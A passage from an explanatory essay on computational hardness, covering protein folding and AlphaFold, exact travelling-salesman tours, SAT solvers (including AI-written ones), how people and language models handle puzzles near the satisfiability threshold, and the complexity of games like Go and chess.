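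| 2 kT | 0.27 | 1.27 | about 1 second |
| 3 kT | 0.10 | 1.10 | about a millionth of a second |

The quantity 1 + K acts as the effective number of positions per link. Without a bias it is 3, as in Levinthal's argument. (The time in the first row is longer than his 10<sup>27</sup> years because this chain tries fewer shapes per second.) An energy penalty of 2 kT, modest by chemical standards, lowers 1 + K to 1.27.

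The search time still grows exponentially with chain length. By the same formula, a chain of 200 links would take nearly 400 years to fold with a bias of 2 kT, but about a hundredth of a second with a bias of 3 kT. The bias makes the search short enough at the relevant lengths, and long natural proteins usually fold in domains, which are sections of one or two hundred amino acids.

Zwanzig and colleagues draw a comparison with Dawkins's weasel phrase, and their model is open to the objection that Dawkins raised against his own program. It assumes that the energy of each link favours the final shape, so the answer is built in from the start. Still, later work supported the general picture. *The Levinthal paradox* (Karplus, 1997) describes how biologists replaced the idea of a random search with that of a bias towards the native state over much of the range of possible shapes. With such a bias,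 a chain can reach the native state by many routes and does not need Levinthal's single pathway. Why real proteins have this bias remains to be explained.

### Proofs that folding is hard

Levinthal's numbers do not show that predicting a protein's shape is hard for a computer. *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction* points out that, without further analysis, nobody can rule out an efficient method that is more selective than exhaustive search. For that analysis, theorists needed a precisely defined problem.

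The biophysicist Ken Dill proposed the hydrophobic-polar model as a drastic simplification of folding. It has only two kinds of amino acid, those that avoid water (written 1) and those that don't (written 0). The chain lies on a square grid, with at most one amino acid on each point and neighbours in the chain on neighbouring points. A fold's score is the number of pairs of 1s that are neighbours on the grid but not in the chain. The model assumes that the native state is the fold with the highest score.

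Blopig's *What is the hydrophobic-polar (HP) model?* gives the chain 1001 as the simplest example. The chain scores 0 in a straight line and 1 when bent into a square, which brings its two ends together. It has 36 possible folds on the grid, counting rotations and reflections separately, and 8 of them are squares. A chain of 100 units has about 10<sup>42</sup> possible folds.

*On the Complexity of Protein Folding* (Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues, 1998) proved that finding the best fold in this model is NP-hard. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton had independently proved the same for a three-dimensional grid a few months earlier.

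Crescenzi and colleagues start their proof from another NP-hard problem, deciding whether a network of points has a route that visits every point exactly once. They represent each point by a group of identical strands, whose pattern of 0s and 1s is a code for that point. Codes for connected points differ in fewer places than codes for unconnected ones. The strands score best when they lie side by side and their 1s form a large square, but each place where adjacent codes differ lowers the score. The score is highest if each group lies next to groups for connected points, which is possible only if the network has the required route. Finally, they join the strands into a single chain. A fast method for finding the best fold would therefore also find such routes.

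Crescenzi and colleagues call their result "a more compelling restatement" of Levinthal's puzzle, because it shows that even a vastly simplified form of folding is among the hardest problems of its kind. But the result applies only to solvers that must find the best fold for every possible chain. The chains in the proof are also far larger than proteins. For a network of just ten points, the construction needs more than 10<sup>16</sup> strands of over 10<sup>65</sup> units each, more units in total than there are atoms in the observable universe. A typical protein has a few hundred amino acids. Another proof might work with much shorter chains, but this one gives no reason to expect folding to be hard at the lengths found in cells.

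Approximate methods existed before these proofs. *Fast Protein Folding in the Hydrophobic-hydrophilic Model* (Hart and Istrail, 1995) gave a fast method that always reaches at least three-eighths of the best possible score, though a fold with only three-eighths of the contacts would be little use to a biologist.

### AlphaFold

The writer Ramez Naam cited protein folding in arguing that AI would not improve itself rapidly. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes him: "Even some important scenarios of protein folding are exponentially difficult." In 2020 an AI system nevertheless predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them.

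The system was AlphaFold 2, from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind). Its developers trained it on the roughly 170,000 protein shapes that biologists had measured and deposited in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, and on large databases of sequences whose shapes nobody had measured. They also had an early version predict shapes for about 350,000 more sequences and added its most confident predictions to the training data.

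To predict a new protein's shape, AlphaFold first looks up related sequences, often from other species. These contain clues about which parts of the chain touch. If two amino acids fit together in the folded protein, a mutation that enlarges one would disrupt the fit unless another mutation shrinks the other. The two positions therefore tend to change together across thousands of relatives, even if they are far apart in the chain. AlphaFold's neural network combines such clues with patterns it learned from measured shapes. It computes a position for every atom, rather than trying the possible shapes one by one, and refines the result over a few passes. This takes minutes on a single graphics processor for a typical protein.

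AlphaFold's blind test was the 14th round of CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has taken place every two years since 1994. The organisers give contestants the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is considered comparable to experiment. Its typical error in placing the chain's backbone was about one ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of a carbon atom. In 2022 DeepMind released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, covering nearly every sequence then catalogued.

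By the 16th round, in 2024, the assessors regarded the prediction of single domains as nearly solved, because at least one contestant had predicted the overall shape of each domain correctly. But contestants often failed to predict how antibodies attach to their targets, and they did poorly on RNA, a related chain molecule, when no similar shape was on record.

AlphaFold often fails on proteins with more than one stable shape. In 2024 Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues tested versions of it on proteins that switch between two folds. The programs found both folds for about 35 per cent of the proteins that had probably been in their training data, but for only one of seven that had not. In a 2025 study, Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill altered proteins so that a small molecule should no longer bind. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs often still put the molecule in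 its original place. Both results suggest that the programs rely partly on memorized examples where a physical calculation would have given a different answer.

General reasoning ability does not yet replace this specialised training. In *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, Faisal (2026) reports that OpenAI's best internal model averaged 0.38 when predicting complete shapes from sequences alone, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The specialised predictor ESMFold2 averaged 0.93. Scores below 0.5 usually mean that the overall fold is wrong. OpenAI's model did very well on other tasks in protein science, so the size of the search space does not explain the gap between the two systems.

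### Why the hardness proofs still stand

AlphaFold is consistent with the proofs, which show that it is hard for one method to find the lowest-energy fold of every possible chain. AlphaFold estimates how reliable each prediction is but doesn't guarantee that a shape has the lowest energy, and it handles natural proteins much better than arbitrary chains.

Natural proteins differ from random chains of amino acids. In a random chain, a position that stabilizes one part usually strains another, so the chain tends to get stuck in one of many moderately stable shapes. Such a chain would be useless or harmful in a living cell, and natural selection has had billions of years to remove sequences like it. The remaining sequences are mostly chains whose parts are stable in the same overall shape, which explains the bias that Zwanzig and colleagues had to assume.

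The proofs make it unlikely that every chain can quickly settle into its lowest-energy shape. If every chain could, and real folding is at least as hard as the grid version, a chemist could encode a routing puzzle in a chain, let it fold and read off the answer. By the extended Church–Turing thesis, a computer could simulate the molecule with only a polynomial slowdown, so it could also solve NP-hard problems quickly. If no computer can do that, some chains must fail to find their lowest-energy shape in any reasonable time. Natural proteins may not always find theirs either. Many can clump into fibres that are more stable than their working shape, as happens in prion diseases such as BSE.

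AlphaFold also benefits from a search that had already taken place. Enormous numbers of mutations arose over the course of evolution, and the surviving sequences record which combinations work. Biologists then spent half a century measuring protein shapes in the laboratory. Before 2020 they had the same laws of physics and a growing archive of shapes, but their prediction programs still failed on most proteins. The problem was hard for them because they lacked a good enough method for using the data, a difficulty that a more capable solver can overcome.

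### Designing proteins to order

Protein design is the reverse task of finding an amino acid sequence that does a given job, such as attaching to a particular molecule in the body. A chain of 60 amino acids has 20<sup>60</sup>, or about 10<sup>78</sup>, possible sequences. Evolution may never have produced one that does the job, so the designer can't count on finding related proteins to work from.

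OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports laboratory tests of small proteins that GPT-6.2, a general-purpose language model, designed to attach to five human proteins. According to Faisal, 35 of the 322 designs (10.9 per cent) showed evidence of binding. More than half of these 35 were for one target, an immune-system protein called IL-17A, and only one was for the hardest target, TrkA.

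GPT-6.2 proposed the three-dimensional shapes by reasoning and writing code. A specialised program then chose the amino acids for each shape, and two others, one of them ESMFold2, screened the candidates before the laboratory made any. The hit rate therefore reflects the combination of GPT-6.2 and these programs. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares it with the 19 per cent reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. The two campaigns shared only three of their five targets, so the comparison is rough.

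Random search does far worse, but better than the figure of 10<sup>78</sup> suggests. In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak made about 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> random proteins, each with a stretch of 80 random amino acids, and selected those that attached to ATP, a small molecule that carries energy in cells. They estimated that about one random sequence in 10<sup>11</sup> could do this. A hit rate of one in nine is some ten billion times higher. Attaching to ATP and attaching to a human protein are different tasks, so that factor could easily be off by several powers of ten, but the gap is very large on any reasonable estimate.

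Keefe and Szostak's experiment also shows why the size of a search space can mislead. Their proteins had 20<sup>80</sup>, or about 10<sup>104</sup>, possible sequences, and they sampled only a tiny fraction of them. They succeeded because a great many sequences work. The expected length of a random search depends on the proportion of sequences that work, so a problem with 10<sup>104</sup> candidates may need only 10<sup>11</sup> tries. Test tubes can hold that many molecules, which made blind search feasible for this task.

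Programs that predict protein shapes give designers part of their advantage over blind search. They can reject most bad candidates before the lab work that would otherwise be the only way to learn whether a sequence works, and they let designers revise a sequence that almost works. The advantage is larger when designers start with most of a working protein. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's models also rewrote the target-binding parts of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions, or 70 per cent, still bound.

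Attaching to a target is only the first requirement for a medicine. Faisal notes that OpenAI published no measurements of how tightly the proteins bind, how potent they are or whether they are toxic. Nobody can yet predict such effects in a living body as reliably as they can predict the shape of a single protein domain, so drug developers still have to test for them in animals and people, and each test can take months.

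## Delivery routes and logic puzzles

Most natural proteins fold well because evolution removed the chains that didn't. No similar process filters out hard delivery routes or logic puzzles, so solvers must handle whatever instances customers and engineers give them.

In the travelling salesman problem, a driver needs the shortest tour that visits every stop once and returns to the start. With n stops and a fixed starting point, there are n − 1 choices for the next stop, n − 2 for the one after, and so on. This counts each tour twice, once in each direction, so there are (n − 1)!/2 different tours. The logic puzzles, like the host's guest list, are instances of satisfiability. Satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem are both NP-hard.

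### An exact tour of 85,900 stops

A brute-force search for the best route between 22 cities must check some 2.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> tours, which would take 800 years at a billion tours a second. The Washington Post once told its readers that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route, which is about right for brute force. In the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*, the mathematician William Cook and his colleagues object that such statements assume a solver must check the tours one by one. Their programs found the shortest tour of 383 Korean mountain peaks in 0.88 seconds on a desktop computer, according to the university's *More Tours of South Korea*.

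Even a method that works on every instance can beat brute force by a wide margin. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published one that takes roughly n² × 2<sup>n</sup> steps. For 22 stops that is about two billion, which a laptop can do in seconds. But the number of steps still grows exponentially, and 85,900 stops would need about 10<sup>25,868</sup>.

Solvers have found the shortest tour of one set of 85,900 stops, even though there are more than 10<sup>386,000</sup> possible tours. The University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* traces the problem to a chip-design task at Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) explains the proof that the tour is the shortest.

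They began with a good tour from a local-improvement program. Such a program starts with any tour, removes a few links and reconnects the pieces in a shorter way if it can. It repeats this until no such change helps. The length of each new tour provides feedback, but the program can get stuck on a tour that is far from the best. LKH, a program by the Danish computer scientist Keld Helsgaun, reduces this risk by exchanging several links at a time. It found a tour of 142,382,641 units.

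A search like this can't prove that no shorter tour exists. For that, the team needed a lower bound, a length that no tour can be shorter than. They got one from a relaxation, which is an easier version of the problem with some of the rules left out. In the relaxation, each possible link between two stops has a value from 0 to 1, so a link can be partly used. The values of the links at each stop must add up to two, because a driver arrives once and leaves once. Linear programming, a standard technique, quickly finds the values that give the smallest total length, where each link's length is multiplied by its value. Every real tour also obeys these rules, so no tour can be shorter than that total.

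Suppose six villages form two groups of three. Villages in the same group are 1 kilometre apart, and villages in different groups are 10 kilometres apart. The shortest solution to the relaxation is two separate triangles with a total length of 6 kilometres. This isn't a tour, because the driver never gets from one group to the other. To exclude it, we require the links between the groups to have a total value of at least two, since a driver who leaves a group has to come back. The links in any solution have a total value of six. At least two of that must be on 10-kilometre links, and the rest can be on 1-kilometre links, so no solution can be shorter than 24 kilometres. A tour of 24 kilometres exists, so it must be a shortest one, and proving this doesn't require comparing all 60 tours.

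Mathematicians call such a rule a cutting plane. Every tour obeys it, but the current solution to the relaxation violates it. George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson introduced the method in 1954 with a tour of 49 American cities. They proved that it was the shortest of about 6 × 10<sup>60</sup> possible tours, and the proof was short enough to check by hand.

The relaxation for 85,900 stops eventually contained 18,312 extra rules. They raised the floor to within 963 units of Helsgaun's tour, a gap of about seven parts in a million. The small gap also let the team reduce the 3.7 billion possible links to 265,259. If forcing a link into the solution pushes the floor above the length of the known tour, no better tour can use that link.

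The team closed the gap by branching. A tour crosses the boundary around any group of stops an even number of times, so they could divide all tours into those that cross a given boundary exactly twice and those that cross it at least four times. This gives each part an extra rule, which can raise its floor. They kept dividing until every part had a floor above 142,382,640. Lengths in this instance are whole numbers, so no tour can be shorter than 142,382,641, the length of Helsgaun's tour, which is therefore optimal.

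The work took more than 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. A separate program later checked the proof in the equivalent of 24 days on one machine. Whenever the lower bound on tour length for one part of the search exceeded the length of the known tour, that ruled out an astronomical number of candidates at once, so neither program had to list them individually.

### The bars of South Korea

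Between December 2024 and March 2025, Cook, Daniel Espinoza, Marcos Goycoolea and Helsgaun used the same approach on 81,998 bars in South Korea. The shortest walking tour takes an estimated 178 days, 1 hour, 56 minutes and 17 seconds. This is the largest instance based on real roads that anyone has solved exactly.

The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* reports that Helsgaun had a good tour within an hour of receiving the data. The next day he merged 47 tours into one that turned out to be optimal, but proving this took another three months. The table compares this tour with the team's earlier road tours.

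| Stops | Year solved | Parts in the branching search | Processor time (rough estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 49,603 US historic sites | 2016 | 830,505 | 231 years |
| 49,687 UK pubs | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 years |
| 57,912 Dutch monuments | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 years |
| 40,426 Japanese shops | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 years |
| 81,998 Korean bars | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 years |

The Korean instance has twice as many stops as the Japanese one but took about the same processor time. The team had spent longer on cutting planes and compared 16 possible divisions before choosing each one. They wonder whether they were also lucky, but they can't repeat such a computation often enough to tell.

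The next instance may not be as easy to solve. *On the Solution of Traveling Salesman Problems* (1998), written by the developers of the salesman software when the record was far smaller, warned that cutting planes might take prohibitively long on some instances. The software needs only its default settings to solve a tour of 2,141 bars in Daejeon, but the largest instances also require human judgement. Researchers watch the gap between the tour's length and the lower bound, and change tactics as they go.

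### Settling for a nearly shortest route

A delivery company rarely needs the shortest route, and some fast methods guarantee one that is nearly as short. In 1976 Nicos Christofides described a polynomial-time method whose tours are at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest, provided that a detour is never shorter than the direct trip. For stops on a flat map, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell later showed that polynomial-time methods can reduce that limit to any chosen percentage above zero, although the running time rises steeply as the percentage shrinks.

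Good approximate answers are much harder to guarantee for guest-list puzzles than for delivery routes. By Håstad's theorem, guaranteeing that more than seven-eighths of the conditions are met is already NP-hard. Two problems can therefore both be NP-hard and still differ greatly in how hard it is to find a good but imperfect answer.

Solvers usually do much better than their guarantees, and a relaxation can show how much better on a particular instance. The Waterloo team found a tour of 1,331,906,450 stars that is at most 1.0038 times as long as the shortest, according to a reader's comment under geeknews's post *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*. An excess of that size would add less than two minutes to an eight-hour delivery round.

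In a well-known problem that asks for the shortest tour of towns and cities across the world, the best tour found so far may be almost as short as possible. In October 2025 Yuichi Nagata shortened the record tour by 44 metres out of 7.5 million kilometres, according to the University of Waterloo. The previous record had stood since February 2021. Nobody has proved that the new tour is the shortest.

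Methods this good leave a cleverer designer little room for improvement, at least on this problem. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI coding agents, one of which ran on GPT-6 Astra. The agents improved a salesman solver based on EAX, the method that Nagata used, but no more than a simple change of settings would have. The salesman solvers they wrote from scratch were far worse than the expert programs. The agents did better on a simpler problem, choosing the order in which jobs should pass through a line of machines. There, the solvers they wrote from scratch beat the human-designed ones in the comparison.

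### How a solver handles a guest list

Computer scientists call each yes-or-no choice a variable, each condition a clause and the whole puzzle a formula. Modern satisfiability solvers rely on two techniques, unit propagation and clause learning, which a puzzle with four people is enough to illustrate. Ann, Ben, Carla and Dan can each come or stay away, so there are 16 guest lists. The conditions are:

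1. Ann stays away, or Ben comes.
2. Ann stays away, or Ben stays away, or Carla comes.
3. Ben stays away, or Carla stays away.
4. Ann comes, or Ben comes, or Dan comes.
5. Ann comes, or Carla comes, or Dan stays away.

The solver starts with a guess, say that Dan comes. This satisfies condition 4 but forces nothing else. It then guesses that Ann comes. Condition 1 can now hold only if Ben comes, and since Ann and Ben are both coming, condition 2 forces Carla to come. Whenever a condition has one option left, the solver takes it, which is called unit propagation. Ben and Carla are now both coming, which breaks condition 3.

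A simple solver would undo its last guess and carry on, but a clause-learning solver first traces the cause of the failure. Condition 3 broke because Ben and Carla came. Carla came because Ann and Ben did, and Ben came because Ann did. Dan's attendance played no part. The solver therefore adds a new condition, "Ann stays away," which eliminates eight of the 16 lists. Without it, the solver might later change its guess about Dan and reach the same failure again.

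It now starts over with Ann staying away and again guesses that Dan comes. Condition 5 forces Carla to come, and condition 3 forces Ben to stay away. Every condition holds, so Carla and Dan make a valid guest list.

Each failure thus yields a condition that rules out many other candidates, and solvers can accumulate millions of these learned conditions. If the conditions eventually contradict one another without any guesses, the formula has no solution, and a separate program can check the list of conditions as a proof. Brute-force search would fail on a formula with 100 variables, but modern solvers can handle formulas with millions of variables and clauses, as *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) notes.

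### Colouring the numbers

In 2016 solvers settled a mathematical question that had been open for decades and for which Ronald Graham had offered a prize. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that it is impossible to colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour.

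Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek investigated whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can each be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple (a² + b² = c²) is all one colour. They turned the question into a formula with one variable per number and two clauses per triple, one to rule out three reds and one to rule out three blues. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825, which have 2<sup>7,825</sup>, or about 10<sup>2,355</sup>, possible colourings.

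One solver, which looks ahead to see which choices will have the most consequences, first split the formula into a million cases. A clause-learning solver then refuted each of them. The average case covered more than 10<sup>2,349</sup> colourings. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes.

No person could read such a proof, but computers can check it. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes an independent check by a formally verified program. The program took 12 minutes to confirm that the million cases covered every possibility and 2,608 days of processor time to confirm that each case was impossible, compared with 508 days to find the reconstructed proof.

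### Solvers written by AI

People can use solvers written by AI without trusting the code, because a computer can check the answers. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), AI agents revised five leading solvers from 2024 over 70 rounds, keeping the changes that made them faster on the 2024 competition formulas. The best of the new solvers solved 347 formulas from the 2025 competition, which the agents had not seen, while that year's winner solved 334 on the same machines.

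That 4 per cent gain came from refining general-purpose solvers. Green and colleagues got much larger gains from specialised ones. They collected 189 families of formulas, each from a single source such as a particular program for checking software. The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a new solver from scratch for each family. Each solver cost $37 on average and took about an hour and a half to write. The researchers withheld a fifth of each family for testing, so that the AI could not just store the answers.

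Including the time to check their answers, the specialist solvers were five times as fast on average as earlier competition winners, and at least a hundred times as fast on 14 per cent of the families. They matched or beat the best of four past winners on 64 per cent of the families. Their advantage came largely from recovering structure that the translation into clauses had hidden. For example, some formulas describe an attempt to place more rooks on a chessboard than it has rows, with no two in the same row. A general solver treats such a formula as just a long list of clauses and works through combinations of them, while the specialist counts the rooks and rows and concludes that the placement is impossible.

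A formula can be hard for one method but easy for another. Suppose every condition says that an odd (or even) number of certain people must come. Clause-learning solvers can need exponentially long proofs to show that such conditions contradict one another, but Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook technique for solving simultaneous equations, does it in polynomial time.

Green and colleagues built a solver from more than a hundred early specialists, and it won the SAT track of the 2026 SAT Competition. The SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* lists awards for AI-written and AI-tuned programs separately from the regular prizes. The winner of the main track, satsuma-iter+kissat, solved 276 formulas with a limit of 5,000 seconds each.

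Extra hardware helped less than one might expect. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), by the research group SAtRes, reports that the group's own solver, Mallob, solved 300 formulas on 32 cores with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 301 on 800 cores with a limit of 200 seconds. The larger machine was allowed five times as much processor time per formula and solved one more, though it delivered its answers sooner.

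### Where solvers fail

Formulas from software, chip design and mathematics have structure because people made them for a purpose, while random formulas have almost none. To make a random formula, a computer picks three variables at random for each clause and randomly chooses whether each should be true or false. The difficulty of random formulas depends mainly on the number of clauses per variable.

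With n variables there are 2<sup>n</sup> assignments, and each clause rules out one in eight. If there are α clauses per variable, the average number of solutions is

2<sup>n</sup> × (7/8)<sup>αn</sup> = (2 × (7/8)<sup>α</sup>)<sup>n</sup>.

The quantity in the outer brackets falls below 1 when α exceeds 5.19, so large formulas beyond that point almost never have a solution. But the share of large formulas with a solution already drops from nearly all to nearly none at an α of about 4.27. Between 4.27 and 5.19, a few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions keep the average high.

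Formulas far below this threshold are easy because many assignments work, and those far above it are easy because contradictions appear after a few guesses. Near the threshold, solvers slow down sharply. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) attributes this slowdown to a lack of useful heuristics, which forces solvers into exhaustive search.

Near the threshold, finding a solution is a very different task from proving that none exists. The physicists Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina introduced a method called survey propagation in 2002. It can find solutions for random formulas with a million variables at 4.2 clauses per variable, but it can't show that a formula has no solution. Olivier Dubois and Gilles Dequen reported in 2001 that their solver could do this for formulas of up to 700 variables.

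Near the threshold, the time such proofs take roughly doubles with every 20 additional variables. The time for brute-force search doubles with every additional variable, so even here good methods have cut the exponent to about a twentieth. For 700 variables, the time increases by a factor of about 2<sup>35</sup> (about 34 billion) instead of 2<sup>700</sup>. But the growth is still exponential, so a thousand times as much computing power adds only about 200 variables. Proofs for formulas with a few thousand variables remain far out of reach of these methods, even on today's largest machines.

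Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved part of this barrier in 1988. They showed that almost all large random formulas with enough clauses to be contradictory need exponentially long proofs in the system of reasoning that clause-learning solvers use. No improvement to such a solver can avoid those long proofs. The theorem doesn't cover other systems of reasoning, and the odd-or-even puzzles show that changing the system can make a large difference. But nobody has found a system that makes the proofs short for random formulas near the threshold.

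### The same puzzles for people

If difficulty lies in the instance and not in the solver, the formulas that slow down a computer should also be hard for a person. Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, using three NP-hard problems posed as yes-or-no questions.

| Task | Question | Puzzles per person | Time limit | Average accuracy |
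| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfiability, 5 variables | Can every clause hold? | 64 | 110 seconds | 87% |
| Salesman, 20 cities | Is there a route no longer than a given limit? | 72 | 40 seconds | 85% |
| Knapsack, 6 items | Can a bag with a weight limit hold a given value? | 72 | 25 seconds | 83% |

The researchers recruited 24 people for the satisfiability task and 23 for the salesman task, and took the knapsack results from an earlier experiment. In the satisfiability task, light bulbs stood for clauses and switches for variables. Participants could click at most 20 times per puzzle, to discourage trial and error.

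The researchers set half of the puzzles near the threshold between mostly solvable and mostly unsolvable ones, where computers slow down. People did worse on these puzzles in all three tasks. The odds of a correct answer were lower by a factor of about eight for the salesman, five for satisfiability and four for the knapsack. Participants also spent longer on these puzzles in the two tasks that let them choose their own time.

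A second measure, for individual puzzles, is the distance between the target and the best achievable result. If the shortest route is 100 kilometres, it is easy to tell that a limit of 150 can be met and a limit of 60 cannot, but hard to tell whether a limit of 99 can. This distance explained 74 per cent of the variation in accuracy between puzzles for the salesman and 47 per cent for the knapsack, but only 17 per cent for satisfiability. The satisfiability result is hard to interpret because every puzzle with a solution had a distance of zero.

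The size of the search space, by contrast, is a poor guide to how well people solve different problems. People were almost equally accurate on the satisfiability puzzles, which had 32 possible assignments, and the salesman puzzles, which had more than 10<sup>16</sup> routes. (The researchers had chosen the sizes and time limits to produce accuracy of around 85 per cent.) People can see at a glance which cities lie close together, but a set of clauses gives them no picture to work with.

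Franco and colleagues also found evidence against the typing monkey as a model of human thought. On puzzles without a solution, participants' accuracy depended on how close the puzzle came to having one, and so did their time on the salesman task. If people tried candidates at random, all such puzzles should take them about equally long, since every try fails. The researchers infer that people rule out whole groups of candidates by reasoning, as solvers do.

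Difficulty for people differs from difficulty for machines in a few ways. Formulas with many surplus clauses are easy for solvers, but participants spent longest on them, probably because there was more to read. People also stop early. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* describes a knapsack experiment with 10 to 12 items in which participants had five minutes per puzzle and almost never used all of it.

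In another knapsack experiment, *Not so smart?*, people found the best load only 50.3 per cent of the time. The researchers measured a puzzle's difficulty by how many items a solver had to put in the bag before a simple heuristic could complete the load correctly. The heuristic adds the items that offer the most value for their weight. The number ranged from zero on the easiest puzzles to four on the hardest. Participants did worse as it rose, so the puzzles that were harder for a simple program also tended to be harder for people.

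### The same puzzles for language models

Hazra and colleagues began testing language models on graded formulas with *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024). For their 2025 paper, they generated about 5,000 random formulas with up to ten variables and presented many of them as menus. Each diner liked some dishes and disliked others, and the model had to choose a set of dishes that satisfied everyone or report that none existed.

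GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well on the easy formulas, but their accuracy fell to around 10 per cent near the threshold. They also did better on formulas with more solutions, as people did in the experiments by Franco and colleagues. DeepSeek R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, was more accurate on the hard formulas than the others were on the easy ones. Its accuracy hardly depended on the number of solutions. In its written reasoning, it made a choice, followed the consequences and backed up when it met a contradiction, much like a simple solver.

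Reasoning models still did poorly on longer formulas a year later. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on more than 2,700 formulas with three variables per clause. With 75 variables, most models called nearly every formula satisfiable, regardless of the number of clauses. This made them look accurate on sets in which most formulas had solutions. The people in Franco's study more often made the opposite mistake of missing solutions that existed.

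Zhang and colleagues exposed lucky guesses by taking formulas without a solution and making each one solvable with a single small edit, such as reversing one variable in one clause. A model scored a point only if it judged both versions correctly, so answering "satisfiable" every time would score 0, and tossing a coin would score 0.25 on average. GPT-5 scored 0.79 on formulas with 25 variables and 0.35 on those with 50, where only about a fifth of its runs finished in time.

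The same problems were hard for the models as for solvers, and for broadly the same reason. When each clause had only two variables, which puts satisfiability in P, GPT-5 performed well even with 50 variables. Zhang and colleagues also translated formulas into two other NP-hard problems, one about networks and one about packing boxes. Most models gave the same answer to a formula and its translation more than 80 per cent of the time, so wording alone did not explain their mistakes.

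The size of problem each solver can handle varies far more than the location of the peak. Franco's participants worked on five variables, and GPT-5 ran into trouble between 25 and 50. MiniSat, a free solver from 2003, produced the correct answers used to test both sets of models, including those for all the formulas with 75 variables. These figures come from different tests, and the language models had no tools, but that can't explain such large differences in scale.

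Access to tools changes the ranking. GPT-5 timed out on a 50-variable formula when it had to reason through it in words. Less than a year later, GPT-5.6 Sol had a computer to run its code on and wrote specialist solvers that were faster than former competition winners. People had made the same change decades earlier, when they stopped working through formulas by hand and wrote the first solvers.

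## Go, poker and the equilibria of games

Unlike a map of delivery stops, which stays the same while a solver works on it, a game has an opponent who responds to every move. The solver needs a move that works against every possible reply, then a next move that works against every reply to it, and so on.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. Each of the 361 points is empty, black or white, so there are 3<sup>361</sup>, or about 1.7 × 10<sup>172</sup>, arrangements. An arrangement is legal if every connected group of stones touches at least one empty point. John Tromp's *The Number of Legal Go Positions* gives the exact number of legal arrangements, about 2.08 × 10<sup>170</sup>, or 1.2 per cent of the total.

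The method in Tromp and Farnebäck's *Combinatorics of Go* (2016) counts those positions without listing them. It fills in the board gradually and records only the details along the edge of the filled part that affect how the rest can be completed, because partial positions that share those details can be completed in the same ways. Each extra line of width multiplies the work by at most about 5.4.

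A game can have a huge number of positions and still be easy to play perfectly. Aviezri Fraenkel's example is nim, in which players take turns removing any number of tokens from one heap, and whoever takes the last token wins. With 361 heaps of at most two tokens each, nim has 3<sup>361</sup> positions, more than the number of legal positions in Go. A child can still play it perfectly by leaving an even number of one-token heaps and an even number of two-token heaps after every move.

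### A lower bound that needs no conjecture

In 1981 Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein gave a better reason to think chess is hard. They proved that, for chess on boards of any size, deciding whether a player can force a win from a given position is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, and a complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

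NP-hardness makes a problem intractable only if P ≠ NP. An EXPTIME-complete problem is intractable even without that assumption, because theorists proved in the 1960s that some problems in EXPTIME have no polynomial-time method. They described a program that takes another program's code as input, runs that program on the same code for an exponential number of steps, and then gives the opposite answer. No polynomial-time program can match it on every input, because the two disagree when the input is the polynomial-time program's own code. Every EXPTIME-complete problem is at least as hard as the problem this program solves, so none has a polynomial-time method. Demaine and Hearn's *Playing Games with Algorithms* describes such results as "one of the few types of true lower bounds in complexity theory".

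A board game can be as hard as predicting an exponentially long computation. *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) explains why with an artificial game about a computation, which it then encodes in "Linear Chess", a toy game on a single row of squares.

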